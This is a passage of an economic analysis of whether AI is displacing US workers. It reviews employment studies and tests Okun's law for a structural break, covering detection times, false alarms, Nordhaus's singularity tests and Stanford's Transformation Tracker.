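The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

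### Automation and assistance

The Anthropic index allows a more specific test. If displacement explains the gap, employment should fall where people delegate tasks to AI (automation) and hold up where they work alongside it (augmentation). Brynjolfsson and his coauthors entered automation, augmentation and total Claude use into one regression for each age group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, only automation was associated with lower employment, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in automation. This association weakened steadily with age. Among workers over 40, augmentation was associated with slightly higher employment.

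They call this their most direct evidence on mechanism, and it is hard to explain with interest rates, because there is no particular reason higher or lower rates would hit jobs where Claude's users delegate. But Claude's users are not a cross-section of the workforce, and Claude itself did the classifying. Users also use Claude most in the occupations where they delegate most. The average occupation in that group accounts for 0.73 percent of conversations, compared with 0.05 percent in the group where they delegate least. The pattern therefore depends on how well the regression separates delegation from overall use, which rise together.

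### Fewer hires or more layoffs?

Employment in an occupation can shrink because more people leave or because fewer join. In the ADP data, both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022. Departures among young workers slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what a wave of AI layoffs would produce. The employment gap between the two groups came from weaker hiring in the most exposed occupations.

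Barış Kaymak of the Cleveland Fed reached a similar conclusion using unemployment data in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026). The paper found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Workers in those occupations are not losing or leaving their jobs any faster, but once unemployed, they take longer to find new ones.

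In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) used a statistical model to group people by how steadily they work. About 55 percent are almost always employed, and another 14 percent work steadily but lose jobs more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the chance that an unemployed person would find a job fell by 13 percentage points in the first group and 2 points in the second. The gap was narrower in the 2008–2009 recession, when the falls were 19 and 10 points. Since 2023 the decline has been largest in occupations more exposed to AI.

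Borovičková and Macaluso's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that AI is driving this shift. Programmers, engineers and financial analysts rank high on the paper's patent-based score, but technology firms also over-hired these workers in 2021. Borovičková and Macaluso attribute a similar gap in the early 2000s to the spread of personal computers, but the collapse of internet companies, which put many programmers out of work at once, explains it at least as well.

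Some evidence does point to layoffs. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors cite suggestive findings of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers in California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss in the state through unemployment insurance claims. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports Goldman Sachs's finding that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs need about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and older fare worst. In the ADP data, a different age group is affected, and older workers who keep their jobs look fine.

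Whether AI slows hiring or causes layoffs matters for Okun's law, because a graduate who isn't hired may never be counted as unemployed. Economists at the Dallas Fed found that the drop in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations comes mainly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the labor force. Layoffs and slow job-finding among the unemployed contributed less. They think AI has had only a slight effect on the national unemployment rate so far.

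### The missing white-collar jobs

A larger estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which the Burning Glass Institute published with the nonprofit RAISE US in November 2026. Its main finding, as reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had on its 2005–2019 growth path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report also finds that in the year to June 2026, the share of entry-level postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed elsewhere.

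The 700,000 figure is a count, but the 1.5 million figure depends on a trend line from years when the labor force was growing faster than it is now, so some of the shortfall would exist without AI. The institute's researchers also name interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

### Studies that find no effect

Several groups of economists have found little sign of AI's effects in detailed labor market data. Eckhardt and Goldschlag reported in 2025 that unemployment had risen less for the workers most exposed to AI than for others, with broadly the same result across several exposure scores. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, extends their work with newer data. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points for the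 least exposed fifth.

The Budget Lab at Yale has tracked AI's effect on the labor market since October 2025, when it found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). One measure it uses is the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, which should change unusually fast if AI is reshaping the labor market. Brookings notes that over three years the mix had changed about as fast as it did after computers entered offices in 1984 and after the commercial internet arrived in 1996. On October 14, 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

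Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, came to the same view in July 2026, seeing no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory's analysis found no relative rise in unemployment among people whose jobs contain many tasks that users automate with Claude. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He explained that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the O*NET database, so people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 of unemployment between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

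New graduates are the group most likely to show an effect of AI early, and the results for them are mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates with the most exposed majors, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), a September 2026 article by a Dallas Fed economist, also attributes the weak market partly to AI. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. The Census paper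 and Fairlie and Wu's study are less contradictory than they look, because a graduate who takes a badly paid job in a shop lowers the earnings figure but does not raise the unemployment rate.

Studies that compare occupations over longer periods also find little damage. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) uses exposure scores based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot and finds that employment and wages grew in highly exposed occupations from 2019 to 2024. That period ends before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that New York Fed economists found little link between overall AI exposure and falling job postings.

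### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

The strongest objection to the AI explanation is the timing. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and that the decline fits better with rising interest rates. Frank and colleagues found much the same.

This rules out AI as the cause of the first part of the decline, but it is weaker evidence about 2024 and later. SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and his coauthors add controls, the drop in entry-level employment becomes notable only in 2024, when AI models were much better and more firms used them. If high interest rates were the only cause, the gap should have begun to close as rates came down from their peak. Instead, it widened by another four points between July 2025 and June 2026. High rates and over-hiring probably started the decline, and AI may be prolonging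 it, but nobody has yet shown how much each contributed.

### Do firms that adopt AI hire less?

Comparing firms should in principle be more conclusive than comparing occupations, but the results are mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's firm encouraged AI use. This is a problem for the AI explanation, because if AI were the cause, firms that didn't encourage its use should have lost fewer young workers.

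Firms that spend the most on AI seem to be adding workers. SIEPR cites a study in which employment rose by 10 percent in the two years after firms bought business AI tools, and the heaviest spenders accounted for the gain. It also cites Census Bureau data in which only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, split evenly between gains and losses.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead because firms choose whether to adopt it, and an expanding firm has more money for new software and more need for staff. A fair comparison needs firms that were on the same path before one of them adopted AI, and such pairs are hard to find. Firms can also cut hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work later.

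### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how few workers are both young and in exposed jobs. In the Stanford lab's ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs, and 57 percent of that age group worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so young workers in exposed jobs made up about 4 percent of employment. Most of the studies that find no effect rely on the monthly household survey, which has between 44,000 and 51,000 employed respondents of all ages. At the same proportions, about 2,000 of them would be young workers in exposed jobs. The ADP sample has between 250,000 and 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25.

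Unemployment rates by occupation also miss part of what the payroll data capture. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who wants to be a programmer but has never worked as one does not raise the unemployment rate for programmers.

Slower hiring can leave unemployment almost unchanged even among experienced workers, if firms also let fewer people go. When flows in and out of unemployment balance, the unemployment rate is roughly

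$$u = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

where $s$ is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and $f$ is the share of unemployed people who find work. With $s$ at 1 percent and $f$ at 25 percent, the rate is 3.8 percent. If $f$ drops to 22 percent, it rises to 4.3 percent. But if $s$ also falls, to 0.9 percent, the rate is 3.9 percent, and longer job searches hardly show.

None of this fully reconciles Kaymak's result with SIEPR's and McCrory's, since all three test whether unemployment rose more in exposed occupations. Their choice of comparison group probably explains part of the difference. The least exposed workers include many in construction, which high interest rates hurt, so a small relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, or none, could hide a real effect on office workers. The exposure scores also differ, and the effects are so small that moving a few large occupations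 between groups could change their sign.

### How much of the national divergence could this explain?

Suppose that AI caused every bit of the gap in the ADP data. Young workers in exposed occupations made up 57 percent of 7.4 percent of employment, and their number fell 21 points short of the 10 percent growth elsewhere:

$$0.57 \times 0.074 \times 0.21 \approx 0.9\%$$

With about 155 million payroll jobs, that amounts to 1.4 million missing jobs over 43 months. The table compares this with two other estimates. The second row uses half the gap, which is what remains after controlling for education. The third assumes that the whole white-collar shortfall opened after April 2023. The estimates overlap, so they can't be added together.

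| Basis | Missing jobs | Share of employment | Effect on annual job growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed young workers, full gap | 1.4 million | 0.9% | −0.25 point |
| Exposed young workers, half the gap | 0.7 million | 0.45% | −0.12 point |
| White-collar shortfall | 1.5 million | 1.0% | −0.3 point |

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, business output grew 2.4 points faster than hours worked. Even the largest estimate of AI's effect accounts for only about an eighth of that gap. The same estimate could explain up to a third of the recent pickup in productivity growth, from 1.5 percent a year before the pandemic to 2.4 percent.

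The estimates probably overstate job losses. Exposed workers make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the country's workforce, and young people who couldn't get an office job and took a less exposed one count twice, since they shrink one group and enlarge the other. The estimates could be too low if AI is holding down hiring in every occupation, because comparing occupations cannot detect a loss they all share. They also leave out any extra output from existing staff who work faster with AI, which would widen the gap between output and hours even if no jobs were lost.

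Timing also limits how much AI can explain. The young workers' gap grew fairly steadily, by about 30,000 jobs a month, before and after July 2025. Payroll growth dropped from roughly 120,000 jobs a month in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025. A steady drag can lower job growth in both years, but it cannot explain a drop of more than 100,000 jobs a month between them.

The share is smaller still for unemployment. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, find that less exposed workers account for about half of the decline since July 2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment, and the steadiest workers in exposed occupations for at most a third. Unemployment rose by about 0.8 point between July 2023 and March 2026, so the steadiest workers in exposed occupations account for less than 0.3 point of the rise over nearly three years. The typical error of Okun's law in a single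 year is twice that large.

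## How large and how long must a break be to count as evidence?

Estimates so far of AI's effect on unemployment are smaller than the usual yearly error in Okun's law, so one odd year can't show that the law has broken. A forecaster can still test for a break by estimating the law on older data, adding up its later errors, checking whether the intercept or the slope has changed, and then working out what kind of shock would cause that change.

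### Fit the old line and leave it alone

The dynamic form is the right starting point because it allows for slow hiring and firing. Ball, Leigh and Loungani estimated a version for 1948–2013 with quarterly growth that is not annualized:

$$\Delta u_t = 0.355 - 0.220\,g_t - 0.143\,g_{t-1} - 0.073\,g_{t-2} + e_t$$

It has no lagged unemployment terms, which suits this purpose, since those terms would absorb part of a slow drift.

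GDP grew by about 1.06 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 0.55 percent in the second and 0.62 percent in the first. The equation predicts no change in unemployment, and the rate fell by about 0.1 percentage point. The residual is about −0.1, whereas displacement would make it positive. Lowering break-even growth to 2 percent a year makes the intercept 0.22 and brings the residual close to zero.

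The analyst should choose the end of the estimation period before looking at the residuals. If the analyst instead searches for the date at which the line fits worst, an ordinary significance test will exaggerate the break. For AI, the end of 2019 is a sensible cutoff because it precedes both ChatGPT and the pandemic.

Including the pandemic can greatly distort the estimated slope. K-Dense Web's *Estimating Okun's Law in Difference Form for the United States, 1960–2023* (2026), a software company's demonstration, gives a quarterly slope of −0.52, nearly twice the usual figure for an equation without lags. Its summary statistics imply that two quarters of 2020 account for 43 percent of the variation in growth over the 64 years. Without those two quarters, the slope would be about −0.25.

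### Add up the residuals

If the law still holds, positive and negative residuals should roughly cancel. If AI adds $d$ points to unemployment every year, the residuals should instead sum to about $dT$ after $T$ years. For independent residuals of typical size $s$, the standard error of that sum is $s\sqrt{T}$. The sum grows faster than its standard error, so a drift too small to detect in any single year can eventually show up.

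It helps to run a second total for employment. Ball, Leigh and Loungani derive Okun's law from two links, each with its own error:

$$E - E^* = \gamma\,(Y - Y^*) + \eta, \qquad U - U^* = \delta\,(E - E^*) + \mu$$

$E$ and $Y$ are the logarithms of employment and output, $U$ is the unemployment rate, and the stars mark long-run levels. Substituting one equation into the other gives an Okun residual of $\mu + \delta\eta$, with $\delta$ estimated at about −0.73. If AI removes 1 percent of the jobs that output would normally support, $\eta$ is −1 percent and the residual rises by 0.73 point. If the people who lost those jobs stop looking for work, $\mu$ falls and can cancel the whole rise, but the employment equation would still show the loss.

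The employment equation helps to show that the break after 2011 came from people leaving the labor force, which made unemployment fall further than output implied. By late 2014, unemployment had dropped almost three points relative to its old normal level while the output gap had widened by about two, yet employment was still about where output implied. After the 2008–2009 recession, employment was 0.7 to 0.9 percent below its predicted level for three quarters, but a gap of that size is not unusual when the equation's typical error is 0.54 percent.

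### Has the intercept moved, or the slope?

A positive total shows that unemployment is higher than predicted without showing how the line has changed. To find out, set a marker $D_t$ to 0 before the suspected break and 1 after it, and measure growth from the old break-even rate $g_0$:

$$\Delta u_t = -b\,(g_t - g_0) + m\,D_t + k\,D_t\,(g_t - g_0) + e_t$$

Here $m$ is how much unemployment now changes in a quarter when output grows at the rate that used to hold it steady, and $k$ is the change in the slope.

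Measuring growth from $g_0$ matters more than it may seem. K-Dense Web tested for a break at the end of 1990 using ordinary growth rates. The intercept rose by 0.21 point a quarter, which could pass for displacement. But the slope also steepened, from −0.26 to −0.71, and break-even growth fell from 3.6 to 2.5 percent a year. At the old break-even rate of 0.889 percent a quarter, the new line gives

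$$0.440 - 0.714 \times 0.889 = -0.19$$

Unemployment would now fall by 0.19 percentage point a quarter at the growth rate that once kept it level. Displacement would make unemployment rise at that growth rate, so the shift that looked like displacement has the opposite sign.

Displacement should produce a positive $m$, meaning that the economy must grow faster to hold unemployment steady. Faster productivity growth from any source, a faster-growing labor force, and a rise in normal unemployment also make $m$ positive. A positive $m$ is therefore necessary for the AI explanation but far from sufficient.

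A change in the slope is harder to interpret. If firms met rising demand with software instead of new staff, growth would reduce unemployment less and the slope would flatten. It would also flatten if firms kept more of their staff in slumps, as Brzozowski and Siwińska-Gorzelak think firms with robots do. The estimate can also come out flat just because growth hardly varied.

The intercept is easier to measure too. With 12 quarters of data and a typical quarterly error of 0.24 point, the standard error of $m$ is about 0.07 point. The Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario implies an average shift of about 0.35 point a quarter, five times the standard error. The modest scenario implies a shift of 0.06 point, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

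### What kind of shock moved it?

Okun's law relates output to unemployment, and both respond to many other changes in the economy. Blanchard and Quah called its coefficient a "mongrel" in 1989 because it mixes the effects of different shocks. Foroni and Furlanetto (2022), in *Explaining Deviations from Okun's Law*, tried to separate these effects using quarterly data for the United States from 1985 to 2019 and the euro area from 1997 to 2019.

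Their method works like this:

1. Predict output growth, growth in hours worked, inflation, real wage growth and the change in unemployment from the previous four quarters of all five. What the predictions miss is that quarter's surprise in each variable.
2. Treat the five surprises as a mixture of five underlying shocks. Many mixtures fit the data equally well, so theory has to narrow them down.
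3. Draw possible mixtures at random and keep those in which every shock initially moves the variables in the directions that theory predicts. Foroni and Furlanetto kept 10,000.
4. Rebuild the history of output and unemployment as if only one shock had ever occurred, and estimate an Okun coefficient on it. Then compare each series of shocks with the residuals from the ordinary Okun regression.

The table shows the directions they imposed and the American results. "Free" means that they left the direction open.

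| Shock | Output | Hours | Prices | Real wages | Unemployment | Okun coefficient | Correlation with Okun residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | up | up | up | free | down | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| Technology | up | up | down | up | down | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| Structural factors | up | up | down | down | down | −0.80 | −0.33 |
| Labor supply | up | up | down | down | up | +0.13 | 0.43 |
| Automation | up | down | free | free | up | +0.29 | 0.52 |

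Structural factors include workers' bargaining power, unemployment benefits and how well the market matches people to jobs. In the euro area, the residuals from Okun's law had a correlation of 0.48 with automation and 0.47 with labor supply. When unemployment is higher than Okun's law predicts, Foroni and Furlanetto therefore suspect automation, a surge of new workers, or a labor market that has become worse at creating jobs.

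Some of this correlation is built in, because Foroni and Furlanetto defined an automation shock as one that raises output and unemployment together, which tends to produce positive residuals. The finding is the size of the correlation, and 0.52 means that automation shocks account for only about a quarter of the variation in the residuals. Ziegenbein, by contrast, found that the Okun coefficient was largely stable across shocks. Foroni and Furlanetto reply that he left out automation and labor market shocks, which matter most in their model.

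The paper describes its American employment variable as total hours worked, but the data appendix lists average weekly hours per worker. If the appendix is right, an American "automation shock" is a shorter working week rather than a fall in total work. The euro area series does measure total hours and gives similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

The dynamic form makes it easier to distinguish automation from labor supply shocks. When Foroni and Furlanetto added two lags of output, the US coefficient for labor supply shocks changed from +0.13 to −0.21, because new workers soon find jobs and unemployment comes back down. The coefficient for automation rose to +0.41. The residuals still had a 0.40 correlation with labor supply shocks, so an immigration surge can still produce a false signal of automation.

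The bigger difficulty is that "automation" in this model is a pattern, and AI could also produce any of the other patterns. AI that makes workers more productive in the same jobs looks like a technology shock, and the construction of data centers looks like demand. If AI lowers pay while people keep their jobs, the effect will probably show up as structural factors. Conversely, a firm that lays off staff it over-hired in 2021 while its sales keep growing fits the automation pattern perfectly, even if AI played no part. The model can help rule out demand or immigration as the main cause, but identifying AI as the cause requires evidence on where the job losses occur.

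### How long detection takes

Setting the expected total equal to two standard errors gives the waiting time:

$$dT = 2s\sqrt{T} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, residuals measured from the old trend add up to 0.9 point by 2030 in the modest case and 5.0 points in the substantial one. Spread over three and a half years, these totals make $d$ about 0.26 and 1.4 points a year, respectively. The best published figure for $s$ is 0.59, from Ball, Leigh and Loungani.

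| Assumptions | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic $s$ of 0.4 | 9 years | 4 months |
| Published $s$ of 0.59 | 21 years | 9 months |
| Published $s$, residuals correlated at 0.25 | 34 years | about 1 year |
| Same, with an 80 percent chance of detection | about 70 years | about 2 years |

The correlation lengthens the wait because an error in one year tends to carry into the next, so each new year adds less information. The table includes the last row because the formula gives the date when the expected total reaches the threshold, and by then the actual total has only a 50 percent chance of having crossed it.

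Detection in the substantial scenario would also take longer because its effects arrive late. If the yearly effect starts at zero and rises steadily to reach the same 5-point total by 2030, detection with independent residuals takes about two years instead of nine months. Official revisions can erase part of an apparent break, as they did after 2009, so waiting for them can add another year.

An error in the break-even rate is worse than noise because it doesn't average out. It accumulates each year, as a real effect would. The two break-even rates used for recent data, 3.3 and 2 percent, lead to estimates that differ by 0.5 point of unemployment a year, twice the modest scenario's effect. Forecasters therefore can't detect that scenario, however long they wait, unless they know break-even growth to within about half a percentage point. The substantial scenario is large enough to detect despite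 this uncertainty.

### False alarms since 1948

To estimate how often such a test would have signaled a break without AI, the table applies several rules to annual US data from 1949 to 2025, using the line $\Delta u = 1.32 - 0.40\,g$. The two-year and three-year thresholds are two standard errors, allowing for correlated residuals.

| An alarm sounds when | Alarms | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The residual exceeds 0.6 point in one year | 11 in 77 years | 1950, 1954, 1958, 1961, 1963, 1966, 1971, 1975, 1992, 2009, 2020 |
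| Unemployment rises although output grows by more than 3.3 percent | 2 in 77 years | 1963, 1992 |
| Residuals over two years exceed 1.9 points | 1 in 76 windows | 1949–1950 |
| Residuals over three years exceed 2.4 points | 0 in 75 windows | none |

The one-year rule is nearly useless because it raises an alarm in 14 percent of years. Someone who used it for a decade would have almost an 80 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Nine of the eleven alarms came during a recession or in the year after one. The other two came in the mid-1960s, when output grew quickly and break-even growth was probably above the postwar average.

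Small differences in the data can change the list. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that unemployment rose from 5.5 percent in 1962 to 5.7 percent in 1963. The Social Security Administration reports 5.6 percent for both years, which removes the 1963 alarm under the second rule. But it also reports growth of 3.4 percent in 1971, which adds an alarm for that year.

The three-year rule gave no false alarms, and its closest call was 1949–1951, at 2.0 points. But the 75 overlapping windows contain only about 25 separate ones, so the true false-alarm rate could still be one window in nine. The threshold was also set using most of the same years it is tested on, which a forecaster could not do in real time. With a break-even rate of 2 percent, the total for 2008–2010 would have been 2.7 points, a false alarm caused by a financial crisis. The alarm would have ended with the next window, since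 the total for 2009–2011 was only 1.4 points.

### How far should an alarm move a forecaster?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is displacing workers on a large scale. An alarm is 80 percent likely if that is true and 20 percent likely if it is false. After an alarm, the probability is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 31\%$$

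The alarm triples the probability that AI is responsible, from 10 percent to about 30 percent. AI is still the less likely explanation, because most alarms come from the 90 percent of cases in which it is not responsible.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every true case. If the probability of a false alarm falls from 20 to 5 percent, the same alarm raises the forecaster's estimate to 64 percent. If instead the chance of catching a real effect rises from 80 to 100 percent and the probability of a false alarm stays at 20 percent, the estimate rises to only 36 percent. This is a good reason to prefer three years of data to one.

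Three years without a detected break would be strong evidence against the substantial scenario, which the three-year rule would detect about nine times in ten. The rule would detect the modest scenario only about one time in ten, so a forecaster who gave that scenario a 10 percent chance should still give it about 9 percent after three such years.

### Would the answer come too late?

By the time a three-year total has crossed its threshold and survived revision, much of the change will already have happened. The substantial scenario starts in mid-2026, and confirmation might come in 2029, within a year of the scenario's end. In the extreme scenario, unemployment near 12 percent would make the problem obvious without a statistical test.

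The cause of a break takes even longer to establish. In *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out that monthly jobs figures don't show why employment changed, so economists often have to wait for more data. She quotes the economist Pedro Serodio, who warned that "aggregate figures may take a long time to reflect real-world impacts". Alex Imas of the University of Chicago wants a "Manhattan Project" for real-time economic data.

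This objection defeats the test as an early warning, but a slow answer can still settle a disagreement if both sides agree on the rule beforehand. The unemployment rate alone would not be enough to judge Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment, since a financial crisis took the rate to 10 percent in 2009. A rule that also includes output would give both sides less room to reinterpret the result.

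Governments don't have to wait for the same standard of proof. They could extend unemployment benefits after an early alarm and withdraw them if the alarm proves false. At a probability of 31 percent, acting is worthwhile if the gain from acting when AI is the cause is more than about 2.2 times the loss from acting when it isn't (0.69 / 0.31). Temporary help for people without jobs seems to meet that standard easily. Taxes or rules that are hard to reverse should require stronger evidence.

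### A rule for concluding that AI is the cause

A reasonable rule would require all of the following:

1. Okun residuals add up to more than 2.4 points over three years, using data that have been through an annual revision. Each year's break-even rate should reflect current labor force growth but keep the productivity trend from before the suspected break.
2. If the three years include a recession, the three-year total is still above 2.4 points two years after the recession ends.
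3. The shift is in the intercept, measured at the old break-even growth rate. A change in the slope alone doesn't count.
4. Hours worked fall short of what output implies, and a growing labor force does not account for the extra unemployment.
5. The losses are concentrated in the occupations and firms that use AI most, and they continue after over-hiring and high interest rates have stopped being plausible explanations.

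If the first three conditions hold, they establish a break that either faster productivity growth or displacement could explain. With a 10 percent prior and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they would raise the probability of large-scale displacement to about two thirds. To raise it to 90 percent, the last two conditions together would have to be 4.5 times as likely to hold under AI displacement as under the alternatives. That is a demanding standard, and the evidence so far has been mixed.

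US data fall well short of the first condition. With break-even rates that follow the labor force, the residuals for 2024 to 2026 add up to about 0.8 point. For the total to pass 2.4 points by the end of 2028, GDP would have to grow about 3 percent in both 2027 and 2028 while unemployment rose from 4 percent to between 5 and 5.5 percent.

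## Are there better signs of transformative AI?

The divergence test needs years of data, so forecasters would benefit from a sign that appears sooner or points more clearly to AI. Economists have mostly proposed signs based on growth, income and investment, and few involve jobs.

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed the best-known set of signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He uses "singularity" for a point after which improvements in computing make the whole economy grow faster and faster, and he dates it to the year growth passes 20 percent.

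The tests come from a simple model, which Nordhaus (2017) set out in a draft of the paper. Firms combine labor, which grows slowly, with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. Output growth is then

$$g_Y = v\,g_K + (1 - v)\,g_L$$

where $v$ is capital's share of income, $g_K$ is the growth of capital adjusted for its quality, and $g_L$ is the growth of labor. Suppose capital grows by 12 percent a year and labor by 0.5 percent. With a capital share of 35 percent, output grows by 4.5 percent. With a share of 80 percent, it grows by 9.7 percent.

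The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor determines whether capital's share of income rises as capital gets cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, a 10 percent fall in the relative cost of capital leads firms to use over 10 percent more capital per worker. Capital's share then rises, output grows faster, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which speeds up growth again. If the elasticity is below one, capital's share falls, and computers can improve forever without speeding up the economy much, because labor limits output.

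In a simulation with constant labor, capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years. Nordhaus then checked whether American data resembled the early part of that path. The table gives the draft's results.

| Test | Result | Singularity if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous, close to one | – |
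| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative, slower since 1970 | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, about 0.47 point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative, the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | – |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Poor measurement hides fast productivity growth | Negative | – |

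Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in 2021. The title of economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post, *Failed Singularity Model*, suggests instead that the failed predictions count against the model. If Hanson is right, the tests give little information about how far away rapid growth is. The dates also come from straight-line projections, which can't predict a break in trend, and transformative AI would be such a break.

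The projection for capital's share has held up well so far. With workers now receiving 52.7 percent of business output, everything else receives 47.3 percent. At 0.47 point a year, that reaches the 80 percent at which growth takes off in Nordhaus's simulation in

$$\frac{80 - 47.3}{0.47} \approx 70 \text{ years}$$

or about 2096. Ten years of AI progress have barely moved the date.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

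The Stanford Digital Economy Lab turned this exercise into a dashboard in June 2026. The dashboard, called the Transformation Tracker, follows twelve American data series and updates them monthly. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity and hidden productivity because both are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which could rise while firms accumulate machines that don't yet produce much, then fall as each machine produces more.

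| Indicator | Reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral |
| Information processing equipment, share of business equipment | Mild |
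| Software, share of software and research | Mild |
| Software and research, share of business fixed assets | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

The network-adjusted share measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines made the product, its parts and the machines that make the parts, without any paid labor. In electronics, that would be close to computers reproducing themselves, but the share there is flat or slightly falling.

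The lab sets each reading by comparing recent data with a simulated range:

1. Fit a straight line to the series, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measure how long deviations from the line tend to last.
2. Use that fit to generate many artificial histories, and fit a new line to each, which allows for uncertainty about the original line.
3. Simulate the years after 2019 from each new line, on the assumption that the trend went flat in 2010.
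4. Compare the latest one-year average with the simulated values. At or above the 80th percentile the evidence is mild, at or above the 95th it is strong, and at or below the 20th it is contradictory.

Step 3 matters most because the comparison assumes a flat trend after 2010, so a series can be rated "strong" just by rising at the same rate as before. A capital share that gained 0.47 point a year would be 7.5 points above its 2010 level by 2026 without any acceleration. The lab chose this deliberately, since it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. But its notes on both "strong" indicators describe a continuing historical trend, so neither reading shows that anything changed after ChatGPT.

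A flat series would reach the mild or strong category about a fifth of the time by chance, so we would expect two or three such readings from twelve flat series. Six of the twelve indicators reached it, but several of those track the same surge of spending on computers and software, so they are closer to two or three independent pieces of evidence.

Prices can also move these indicators. The lab values equipment at current cost, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that data center demand has pushed up the price of memory chips. Higher chip prices increase computing equipment's share of the total even if nobody installs more chips.

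The readings change slowly. In May, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted seven neutral readings, three mild and two strong. By July, the real interest rate had gone from neutral to mild, but the lab still saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

### Why the tracker leaves out jobs

Neither employment nor unemployment is among the twelve indicators. This is partly because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats employment and wages as a separate question and tracks them on its payroll dashboard. The omission also makes economic sense.

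In Nordhaus's model, the economy can go through a singularity with everyone employed. Labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, yet wages grow by 200 percent a year by year 80 of the simulation because output grows faster than labor's share falls. When he splits workers into two groups and lets computers replace only the unskilled, skilled workers stay fully employed. Unskilled workers' pay falls along with the price of computers, and they leave the labor market if income support pays more than work. Unemployment need not rise in either case.

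The tracker also partly captures employment already, because a gap between output growth and job growth would show up in labor productivity growth. Its productivity reading was neutral in July because output wasn't growing unusually fast, even though hours had hardly grown.

But because the tracker leaves out jobs, it could miss early harm to workers. AI could displace millions of people from office work without making growth explosive, and the tracker would then stay mostly neutral while the labor market deteriorated.

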